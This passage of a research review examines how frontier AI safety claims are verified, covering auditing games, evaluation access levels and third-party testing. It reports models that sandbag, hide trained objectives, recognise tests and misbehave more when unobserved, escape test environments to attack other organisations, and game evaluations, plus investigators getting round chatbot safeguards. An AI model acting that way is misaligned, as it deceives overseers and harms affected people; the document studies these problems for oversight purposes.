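| Summary of an attack exercise, such as "no help towards weapons" | Very high | Almost nothing: the developer gives prose without a protocol |
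| Overall conclusion about large-scale risk | Shapes regulation | Close to nothing: no method to trace |

The ratings are the team's own judgements, not counts of claims. The Index supports the general direction, but the decline is less steep than the table suggests. Two of the 13 companies published enough to rerun their capability tests and one published enough to rerun its risk tests, so outsiders can barely reproduce either kind. The big drop is between academic research and company reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues also put the Index's latest fall at nine points, but that figure is for a weighted average of flagship developers and is not the headline fall that Wan and colleagues report.

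Under their plan for NeurIPS to sort safety claims by who can examine the evidence, a paper would go through these steps:

1. The authors state whether the paper makes a safety claim about a frontier model. The rules cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. They also cover any paper that reports a test for help with mass-casualty weapons, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the model's size and whatever the result.
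2. The authors list each safety claim and the evidence needed to check it. They say which version of the model they tested, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and what remains uncertain. If they leave this out, the claim counts only in a limited form.
3. If publishing the evidence would not materially increase the risk of harm, the claim belongs in the public tier. The authors release the prompts, code, grading rules and model version, and may claim full support.
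4. If publication would be dangerous but confidential review is possible, the claim belongs in the controlled tier. The conference sends the evidence to a secure host, such as a government AI institute. Five to seven reviewers examine it there without seeing the authors' names or keeping copies, then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether it supports the claim. One expert is enough if the evidence is proprietary but not hazardous.
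5. If the authors can show the evidence to nobody, the claim belongs in the restricted tier. They must explain why and reword the claim as background.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the tiers with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper's first claim is that safety training raised the model's refusal rate on a public set of prompts from 71% to 94%, which anyone could check. The second claim, that the model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts, goes to the panel. The third is that 90 days of monitoring found no escalating incidents. Because the monitoring data cannot be shared, the paper may mention this result but not use it to justify a release.

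The panel accepts the claim about the threshold, with three caveats. The grading model disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample of answers, nobody tested the evaluated model as an agent with tools, and nobody checked whether it detected that it was being tested. Either of the last two gaps could hide a dangerous capability. A reader who saw only the words "confidentially reviewed" could easily think the panel's approval was stronger than it is.

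### Why an uncheckable claim has to be weaker

Two developers could test their models in secret, one model could pass and the other fail, and both developers could still write "below the danger threshold". If no outsider may see the evidence, readers can't tell which claim is true and have only each developer's word. Rewording the claim as "our internal monitoring found no incidents" keeps readers from mistaking the developer's word for an independent finding, though it doesn't make the claim any truer.

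This rule has a drawback, because developers cannot share the evidence for some true claims. It also applies to bad news, so a developer that found its model had crossed a threshold but could not show anyone the evidence would have to tone down its warning. Companies usually have less reason to invent a warning that delays their product than a reassurance that helps sell it, so treating the two alike discards some information.

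### Could authors game the tiers?

Under the proposal, authors could not avoid the rules by training a small but dangerous model below the computing threshold, because any paper that reports a dangerous-capability test is also covered. They also could not choose a lenient host, because the conference assigns one, though they could petition for a change on grounds such as a conflict of interest.

Companies could still avoid the rules in other ways. Outside the listed dangers, the rules apply only if the paper itself argues that a model is safe enough. A company could therefore submit a paper that reports only a 94% refusal rate, then write "safe to release" in its system card, which the conference does not control. For the listed dangers, it could leave the test out of the paper.

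A developer might also label evidence hazardous when it is only embarrassing. The confidential panel could reject that label, but there would be no panel in the first year. During that year, ordinary reviewers would check only that the forms were present and coherent.

Selective reporting is harder to stop. In the Frontier-7B example, the panel receives the prompts, the scores, the grading instructions and access to the model, but no record of other test runs, so a team could still submit only its mildest result. The panel might catch this by rerunning the test, but its members have only 40 to 60 hours in total for each paper. Requiring teams to report the number of runs, as STREAM does, would at least force a dishonest team to lie outright.

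The panel may also be less independent than it first appears. The main text limits membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, but the detailed rules also admit staff of independent evaluators, provided no single developer supplies most of the evaluator's funding. Staff of an evaluator that got 45% of its income from one company could therefore judge papers by that company's rivals, though not the company's own.

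### Objections to the proposal

Developers can object that the most important tests are too dangerous to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the controlled tier does not require release, and that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine sensitive material in private. This answers the objection in principle, but material could still leak, and the proposed access logs would only help to trace a leak afterwards.

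Strict rules might also drive companies away from conferences, and other researchers would then lose whatever they would have learned from the papers. Readers would still learn something about a claim if the company couldn't let even a confidential panel see its evidence, though not necessarily that the claim is false, since the company may be protecting a trade secret or a customer.

The most damaging objection is that rerunning a test reveals little about how a model behaves in public use, where people attack it and situations arise that the test didn't cover. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that reproducibility doesn't remove this uncertainty, but argue that their scope statements would make it visible. That would help a careful reader, but repeating a misleading test would still produce the same misleading result.

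Even a cooperative developer currently leaves large gaps in what it discloses. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released with a technical report and independent evaluations, but Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk report.

### Findings that only the laboratories can verify

Some of the most important evidence concerns events inside a company. The computer-security researcher Thorsten Holz discusses this in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an editorial published in *Science* in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. The affected organisations could at least examine their own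 records, but those would not show what the developer had asked the model to do or how it got out of the test environment.

These disclosures are more believable than a typical reassurance because they embarrassed the companies that made them. But neither readers nor someone scoring the reports against a checklist can tell how many similar incidents went unreported, because a report that omits an incident looks the same as one from a company that had none.

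## Experiments on how access changes what assessors find

An assessor with access to a model can examine it directly instead of relying on what the developer wrote about it. But nobody knows every flaw in a real model, so it's impossible to say how many an assessor missed. To measure this, researchers train a known flaw into a model, which they call a model organism, and ask people or AI agents to find it. They can then check the assessors' answers and test whether changing what the assessors may see makes them more accurate.

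### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues' first argument against black-box audits is that an assessor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. One bad answer proves that a flaw exists, but many good answers may only mean that the assessor never asked a question that would expose one. A developer that knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

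An assessor with the weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input or to the model's internal state would alter its output. Gradients let the assessor search for failures in a promising direction instead of guessing. The assessor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed. The developer's records help assessors choose tests. If staff have already covered one danger thoroughly, assessors can spend their time on another.

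Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views, to show why access to a model's internals is valuable. Outsiders with black-box access can only collect examples in which the model did not pander. With white-box access, they could check whether the model internally represents the user as conservative or liberal. If it does not, it cannot tailor its answers to the user's politics. That would be strong evidence against this kind of sycophancy, but few capable chatbots are likely to pass the test, because a model has to represent what the user said in order to follow a political conversation.

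*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box testing, the more limited method, on the grounds that it works whatever the model's internal design, is easy to repeat many times, and exposes fewer secrets. Neither side of this argument counted how many more flaws an auditor finds with deeper access, which researchers can measure by planting flaws for auditors to find.

### Human teams

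In the best-known early experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the system that scored its answers during training, then trained it further to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label.

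So outsiders can find an objective that a model has learned to hide. It is much less clear how much any kind of access contributed. Only one team failed, and any difference between it and the others, such as access, experience or luck, would explain the result equally well. Every model in the game also had a hidden objective, so the game did not measure false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners also included models without the behaviour the assessors were looking for. One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they hid their real ability on some tests. A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which ones. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity for signs of deception,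 but could not train the models. In a second phase they got 80 more person-hours and permission to train. The table gives the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% (false alarm) | 49% (cleared) |
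| Baobab | Innocent | 92% (false alarm) | 92% (false alarm) |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% (false alarm) | 95% (false alarm) |

The team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, so even with training access it did slightly worse than coin-flipping. After the first phase, it reported that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

The team had a tool for reading internal activity in the first phase, so this was not a pure black-box audit. Taylor and colleagues think the tool would have led to somewhat better predictions, but harmless quirks in the innocent models also set it off, and the team did not trust it. Training was more useful. Cedar's scores jumped after the team trained it on a single correct answer, so the team changed its mind. The same method recovered the full ability of both sandbaggers, though for Oak only in analysis after the game, because the team had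 run out of time to try it on the relevant test.

An assessor who can train a model may therefore be able to measure what it can do without establishing whether it was hiding anything. This matters for safety claims about dangerous capabilities, which depend more on how capable the model is than on why it concealed a capability. Taylor and colleagues warn that the sandbagging they planted may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model arrives at through its own reasoning.

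The same people worked in both phases, which kept skill roughly constant, but the second phase also gave them more time with models they already knew. No comparison team got the extra 80 hours without training access. The Cedar result is persuasive because the team's reason for changing its mind is on record, but an increase from one correct verdict to two is far too small a basis for estimating the value of access in general.

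### AI agents as auditors

Human teams are expensive and can't repeat a game once they know the answer, whereas AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess.

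The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model well behind today's best. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess matched, which is a generous standard.

| What the auditor had | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus unusual ways of prompting that it had to operate itself | 34.5–35.0% |
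| Chat, plus a helper model that had the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that had the target write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplied the first words of many of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered the target's internals to make it more "honest" | 22.3% |

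The three best methods are all black-box. Tools for reading or altering a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on each of the two groups trained more effectively not to confess. Averaged over all the models, the gains and losses roughly cancel.

This counts against the view that looking inside the model matters most, but it doesn't show that the access outside testers usually get is enough. An ordinary chat window doesn't let a user write the first words of the model's reply or give it unformatted text. A developer could therefore help assessors considerably, without sharing the weights, by relaxing the input format and allowing very large numbers of queries.

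Some individual cases were more favourable to internal tools. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The auditor identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. But two of the black-box methods with a helper succeeded in 15, and no internal tool helped with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

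The auditing agent was part of the problem. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. The "honesty" tool made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use their tools better, so the low scores for internal access may partly reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5.

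Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, also kept the auditor the same and varied what it received. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, each by a secret rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Some models were also trained to explain their rule truthfully, some were trained to explain it falsely, and some had no training in explaining it.

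| Model's training in explanation | Accuracy from ten decisions alone | With the model's explanation added | With the best internal tool added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Asking the model for an explanation was the best method when the explanation was true, but it made results worse when the explanation was false. The best internal tool, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affected the decision, added about four to six points regardless of the model's explanation. With three example decisions instead of ten, it added about ten points for the models that gave no explanation or a false one. Most of the other internal tools made almost no difference.

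Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

0 ≤ best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor could learn from the examples and the model's explanation. It is measured in nats; the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries about 0.69. If a tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the auditor could have learned everything the tool shows by asking the model, the tool adds nothing, however deep the access.

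The lower bound of zero holds because an ideal auditor can ignore a useless tool. The AuditBench agent was not ideal and sometimes did worse with more access. Besides access, a real assessor needs the skill to recognize when a tool is misleading.

### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

The way researchers plant a flaw in a model affects how hard it is to find. AuditBench used different types of training to plant the same 14 behaviours, and the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type and 22.2% for the hardest.

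Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied this using harmless quirks such as a preference for Italian food. They trained 61 small models by seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Internal tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Researchers usually plant a quirk with a short period of extra training at the end. When the team instead built it into one of the model's ordinary training stages, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, it was often harder to detect. Experiments that use the usual method may therefore overstate how well internal tools work.

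The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw can damage the rest of the model. They retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method and found that one internal tool, which had seemed useless, improved most in the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some tools that failed in Pando might do better on an undamaged model. In a separate test on 163 models with planted medical biases, all three internal tools they tried helped the auditor find a racial bias, but one made the auditor worse at finding an age bias.

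The people who prepared the models for Taylor and colleagues were also trying to defeat the assessors, which may have made the flaws harder to find than accidental ones. But players in an auditing game know roughly what kind of flaw to look for, whereas a natural flaw may be one that no assessor thought of. A figure such as 58% is therefore a poor guide to the share of real flaws an audit would catch. Comparisons between tools on the same models are more reliable, though even these can change with how the flaws were planted.

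### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use can look safer than it is. This ability, called evaluation awareness, gives assessors a newer reason to want deeper access. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and leading closed models also scored well above chance. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length.

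A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on whether this recognition changes the behaviour of OpenAI's o3. Researchers edited the model's written reasoning and then let it continue. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. But the effect may not be general. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

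Apollo argues that reading a model's reasoning is not enough, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test 0.8% of the time, but Anthropic found unstated signs of awareness 6.5% of the time using tools that read the model's internal activity. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. An outside assessor with black-box access could not have done either experiment.

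Apollo therefore wants outside assessors to get the model's raw reasoning, a version with fewer safeguards, permission to fine-tune, and access to the model's internal activity. If a company can already make its model less aware of tests, Apollo wants assessors to be able to do so too. Its simplest proposal is that outside testers should get the equivalent of any access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This rule avoids arguments about which access is ideal, but it would give outsiders very little access at a company that tests its own models badly.

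Apollo tests models for all the leading developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Its evidence supports some requests for access better than others. The o3 experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning, but not to read its weights. The Mythos Preview figures support letting assessors read internal activity, but Taylor and colleagues' false alarms show that such readings need checking.

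More realistic tests can reduce the problem without access to internals. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulations of real use with traditional tests of GPT-5.2. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in the simulations were within 2.6 times those in actual use, much closer than the rates in traditional tests. With a gap of that size, a model could still behave better under observation. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

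### What each level of access costs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access, each including everything in the one before. The levels cover access to the model, information about it and time. They are meant to give a concrete meaning to the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires.

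| Level | What the assessor gets | Errors it helps to remove | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, including versions without safety training or filters; raw reasoning; a list of safeguards; brief statements about internal results; at least 20 working days | Mistaking a refusal or a filter for inability; missing obvious weaknesses | Staff time; possible misuse of the unprotected versions |
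| AL2 | Fine-tuning; probabilities of possible next words; the safety filters' responses; a detailed account of the company's test methods | Underestimating hidden abilities; relying on noisy scores from too few samples | Leaks of ways round the safeguards; clues to the model's size and design |
| AL3 | Full access to internal activity and gradients; the filters themselves; full internal test reports and details of training data; more than 20 working days | Missing backdoors or deliberate underperformance; accepting a selective account of internal tests | Possible reconstruction of parts of the model; exposure of training methods; longer supervision and perhaps a later release |

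The first level requires more access than the term "black-box" suggests, because it includes versions of the model without safeguards. It also allows much more time than testers have had in practice. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The second level includes fine-tuning, so it addresses the problem Taylor and colleagues' team had with Cedar. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer this level today, because companies have already offered most of its parts separately. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model. They expect controlled interfaces, on-site work and confidentiality agreements could contain most of the security risks.

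They base their claims about which errors each level of access removes on published research and expert discussions, and they did not compare audits run at each level. The auditing game offers some direct support for the claims about fine-tuning. AuditBench and Pando suggest that access to internal activity helps in some cases, but often only a little. This access also poses the greatest risk of the three to the developer's secrets.

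More access is also little use without time. Taylor and colleagues' team was 95% sure that Yew, an innocent model, was sandbagging. The team had permission to train Yew but never got round to it. Charnock and colleagues make the same point about documents, which assessors cannot use without time to read them.

### Separating skill from access

An experiment that assigned access at random could settle much of this. Each team would audit several models, some at each level of access, in a random order and with the same number of hours per audit. Comparing each team's results across access levels would remove differences in skill between teams, and the random order would keep practice from favouring one level. Some models would have no planted flaw, so that teams could not score well by reporting flaws in every model. Researchers would plant each flaw by several methods to check that the result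 did not depend on one of them.

The number of audits an experiment needs depends on how much access matters. If assessors found 25% of flaws at one level of access and 75% at another, fewer than 20 audits at each level would probably reveal the difference. If the rates were 35% and 50%, it would take about 170 at each level to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and more if the same few teams did them all. AI auditors make such numbers practical. AuditBench ran 896 audits for every set of tools, and repeating them with stronger and weaker AI auditors would show whether skilled assessors gain more from deeper access than unskilled ones.

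Natural flaws, which nobody planted, are harder to include in these experiments because somebody has to know about them first. Developers could supply older versions of their models that contain flaws they discovered later and never made public.

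## Records of outside tests and company responses

Experiments with planted flaws measure how well assessors find faults, but not what a company does when an outsider reports a fault in a real model. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence of how companies respond. They started with 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, and then narrowed the list.

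| Stage | Findings | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | Any distinct result about a frontier model |
| Adverse findings | 211 | An empirical result about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks |
| Significant risks | 179 | An adverse finding that met criteria the team had defined beforehand |
| Adequate public response | 25 (14.0%) | The company documented a specific and proportionate mitigation and credited the finding |
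| No adequate public response | 154 (86.0%) | Everything else among the 179 |

The team judged hazards by the developers' own frameworks, so a company can't easily dismiss a finding by saying that nobody in the industry takes the risk seriously. But this choice also limits the study mainly to catastrophic risks, so it would probably exclude a report that a model discriminates against some job applicants.

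A model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access could count as a response only if the company described it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. A general statement about taking safety seriously would not count, nor would a real fix that the company announced without mentioning the outside report.

### A finding and four replies

A case that became public on 18 November 2026, too late for the dataset, shows how much judgement this coding takes. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT that spring. Investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a plot involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The tests triggered safeguards on all four, including refusals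 and account suspensions, but the investigators got round these safeguards and obtained usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours of testing.

A coder would first have to decide whether to count this as one finding or four. GAO named the platforms but did not say which had helped with which plot, so it is also debatable whether the detailed results concern an identifiable model.

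Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all replied in writing and described their work to strengthen safeguards. Under the Belfer rules, such a reply would count only if it named a specific change and tied it to GAO's tests. Some replies also disputed how much the tests showed. Anthropic said GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance, and GAO agreed. OpenAI asked where details in the plans had come from, and the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. A coder who found these objections persuasive might accept a smaller change as proportionate.

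GAO's report also prompted Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, to call for legislation and say that one of her committee's first hearings in the new Congress would examine AI risks to homeland security. The Belfer Center team documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. A hearing or a speech can lead to a law, but it doesn't oblige a company to fix anything.

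### What the 86% measures

The public record contains no adequate response to 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%), but companies may have dealt with some of these without disclosing it. If they dealt with half of the 154, they acted on 102 findings in total, or 57%. From the public record alone, the share they acted on could be anywhere from 14%, if they dealt with none of the 154, to 100%, if they dealt with all of them.

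A company may have good reasons to keep quiet. An announcement could draw attackers to older versions that still have the weakness. The company may have found the same fault in its own tests, in which case crediting the outsiders would be misleading. It may have replaced the model, or had too little time to respond to a report from the last months of the study. Silence usually doesn't break a rule either, because there is little consensus on how developers should disclose or act on outside results, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes.

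Coding errors are a smaller worry. Whether a response is "specific" and "proportionate" is a matter of opinion, and Casper had argued for giving auditors more access well before this study, so a team more sympathetic to the companies might have accepted more of their responses. But the coders would have to be wrong about 65 of the 154 for the share without an adequate response to fall below half.

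The choice of reports could bias the result in either direction. Government testers have found problems that developers fixed before release, but any of these findings that went unpublished are missing from the dataset. Contracts that let a developer block publication could also have kept out some of the worst results. Nobody outside the companies knows which kind of missing report is more common.

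If a company fixes a problem but doesn't disclose the fix, outsiders gain little confidence because they can't distinguish it from inaction and have no description of the change to check. The best alternative is to repeat the test. The startup Gray Swan publishes a tracker that compares models on 17 risk indicators, including how often they exploit gaps in a test to score well without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. If a later Gemini model scored 5% on the same scenarios, readers would have evidence of improvement whether or not Google mentioned the earlier result. They still wouldn't know whether Google had fixed the underlying behavior or trained the model on similar scenarios.

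Repeating a test is harder when its details are secret or the model is internal. GAO withheld the prompts and methods that got past the safeguards, so most readers can't repeat its tests. Companies have also promised little help with replication. Stelling and colleagues scored one company's safety framework 10% on third-party replication of its safeguard tests, because it offered outside experts only a supplementary role and few details.

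Sometimes a company's action is public but its cause is unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days and published their findings, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and in November the company announced a more limited programme with four organisations. The investigation may have contributed to these steps, but Altman made his promise amid public alarm about the attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Anthropic made a similar commitment the same month.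 A new assessment programme also does not repair the fault that allowed the attack.

### Who tests, and who pays

While the Belfer team started from reports by outsiders, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, starts from developers' system cards. It traces every evaluation cited in 75 cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so average just over two per card.

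Outside organisations contributed a third of the total, but the same ones recur across developers. Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of government agencies and specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Using the same evaluator makes companies easier to compare, but it also means that one evaluator's blind spot can affect several system cards.

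The count treats a quick benchmark and a month of expert attacks as one evaluation each, so it doesn't show which tests influenced a release. It also depends on what developers chose to cite, so an embarrassing outside test might appear in the Belfer dataset but in no system card.

Outside work looks stronger in some areas that system cards neglect. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, found that third parties covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. Developers' reporting was sparse, and was declining on bias and environmental impact. But only developers could give authoritative information on where their data came from or what their infrastructure cost.

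The funding map shows that evaluators' money comes disproportionately from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and that the concentration is significantly greater than chance would produce. This makes evaluators vulnerable if a major funder changes its priorities, though it is not itself a conflict of interest, since a foundation may have no stake in whether a model passes. It also gives critics an easy argument, and Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, expects sceptics of AI safety policy to point to funding links between people who advocate testing and organisations that would profit from it.

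Google DeepMind pays its external evaluators for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). These evaluators ran the tests, but the company's own experts then reviewed the outputs, rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned external tests but did not name the testers, so readers cannot check them for conflicts of interest.

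An evaluator that refuses payment from AI developers can still have ties to them. METR is funded by donations and accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies. But it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because it gets access to unreleased models and can use products without paying for all the computing power, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes classifying such cases by whether the developer could withdraw the resources. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period of the grant, but computing credits from a developer as only partly under its control. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models from the leading companies, also has a financial tie to the industry, since it holds some of its funds in semiconductor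 and AI stocks, according to its *support us* page.

Developers can also limit a test without paying for it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that companies control the terms whether they commission an evaluation or just agree to one. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to spend five business days on OpenAI's Astra model before release and got four. SecureBio disclosed this under a voluntary standard, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The funding map would record SecureBio's work as an outside evaluation without showing how little time it had.

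Commercial ties don't always produce flattering results. Gray Swan developed 12 safety tests with the chipmaker Nvidia, yet it reported that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model in its test of hidden malicious instructions, with a 94.3% chance of compromise. Gray Swan funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. Neither this one case nor the funding map can show how often evaluators are lenient with their partners. The map includes only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, and it records who paid but not whether the payment changed a result.

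### Accurate findings and influential ones

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. A finding must be accurate to validate a claim, and someone must also act on it to protect against a blind spot. Staufer and colleagues write that audits need both rigorous tests and a real place in decisions, but an audit can have one without the other. A company might restrict a model because of an alarming report that later turns out to be wrong, or leave a model unchanged after a correct one.

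Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen if a company advertised that outsiders had tested its model but didn't fix the faults they found. The Belfer team therefore wants formal duties to respond, repair and follow up, modelled on those in regulated industries.

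A reader deciding whether to believe a safety claim should care most about whether it is accurate, which doesn't depend on whether a report embarrassed the company into acting. Some of the most useful evidence leads to no change at the company. If a skilled outside team attacks a safeguard for a month and fails to break it, the company has nothing to repair, but the result strongly supports a claim that the safeguard works. A count of responses to adverse findings would leave out that result.

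Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions that the evaluators examined, and that a new version needs a new assessment. Suppose outsiders obtain dangerous information with 20 of 100 test requests, and the company then announces a new filter. The first result remains true of the old version but is a poor guide to the new one, and the announcement is only another claim by the company. If the outsiders test the new version with 100 requests that the company has not seen and two succeed, readers have direct evidence about that version, with a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 0.2% to 7%.

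A public response that credits the finding makes this retest much easier, because the outsiders then know what changed and in which version. It can also help the company. If the company fixes the fault silently, readers who know only the first result will keep distrusting a model that has improved.

The record of responses is more relevant to a company's promise to fix whatever outside testers find. Nobody can check that promise against the current model, so readers have to judge it by what companies have done before. The public record contains an adequate response to 25 of 179 significant findings, which is weak support for taking such a promise on trust.

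## Accounts by assessors given inside access

An assessor working inside a company can examine the models, the records and sometimes the repair of a fault. Outsiders who see only the company's announcements often can't tell whether the fault was fixed. Since early 2026 a few assessors have worked inside companies and published the terms of their access along with their findings. Nearly all of them worked for or with METR, an experienced assessor that the companies already knew, so a newcomer might get worse terms than their accounts describe.

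### Four companies and one public report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, which is the text a model writes for itself while working on a problem. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

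In the pilot, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report covering all four. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy, but it controlled the conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the text. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit evaluation reports for approval.

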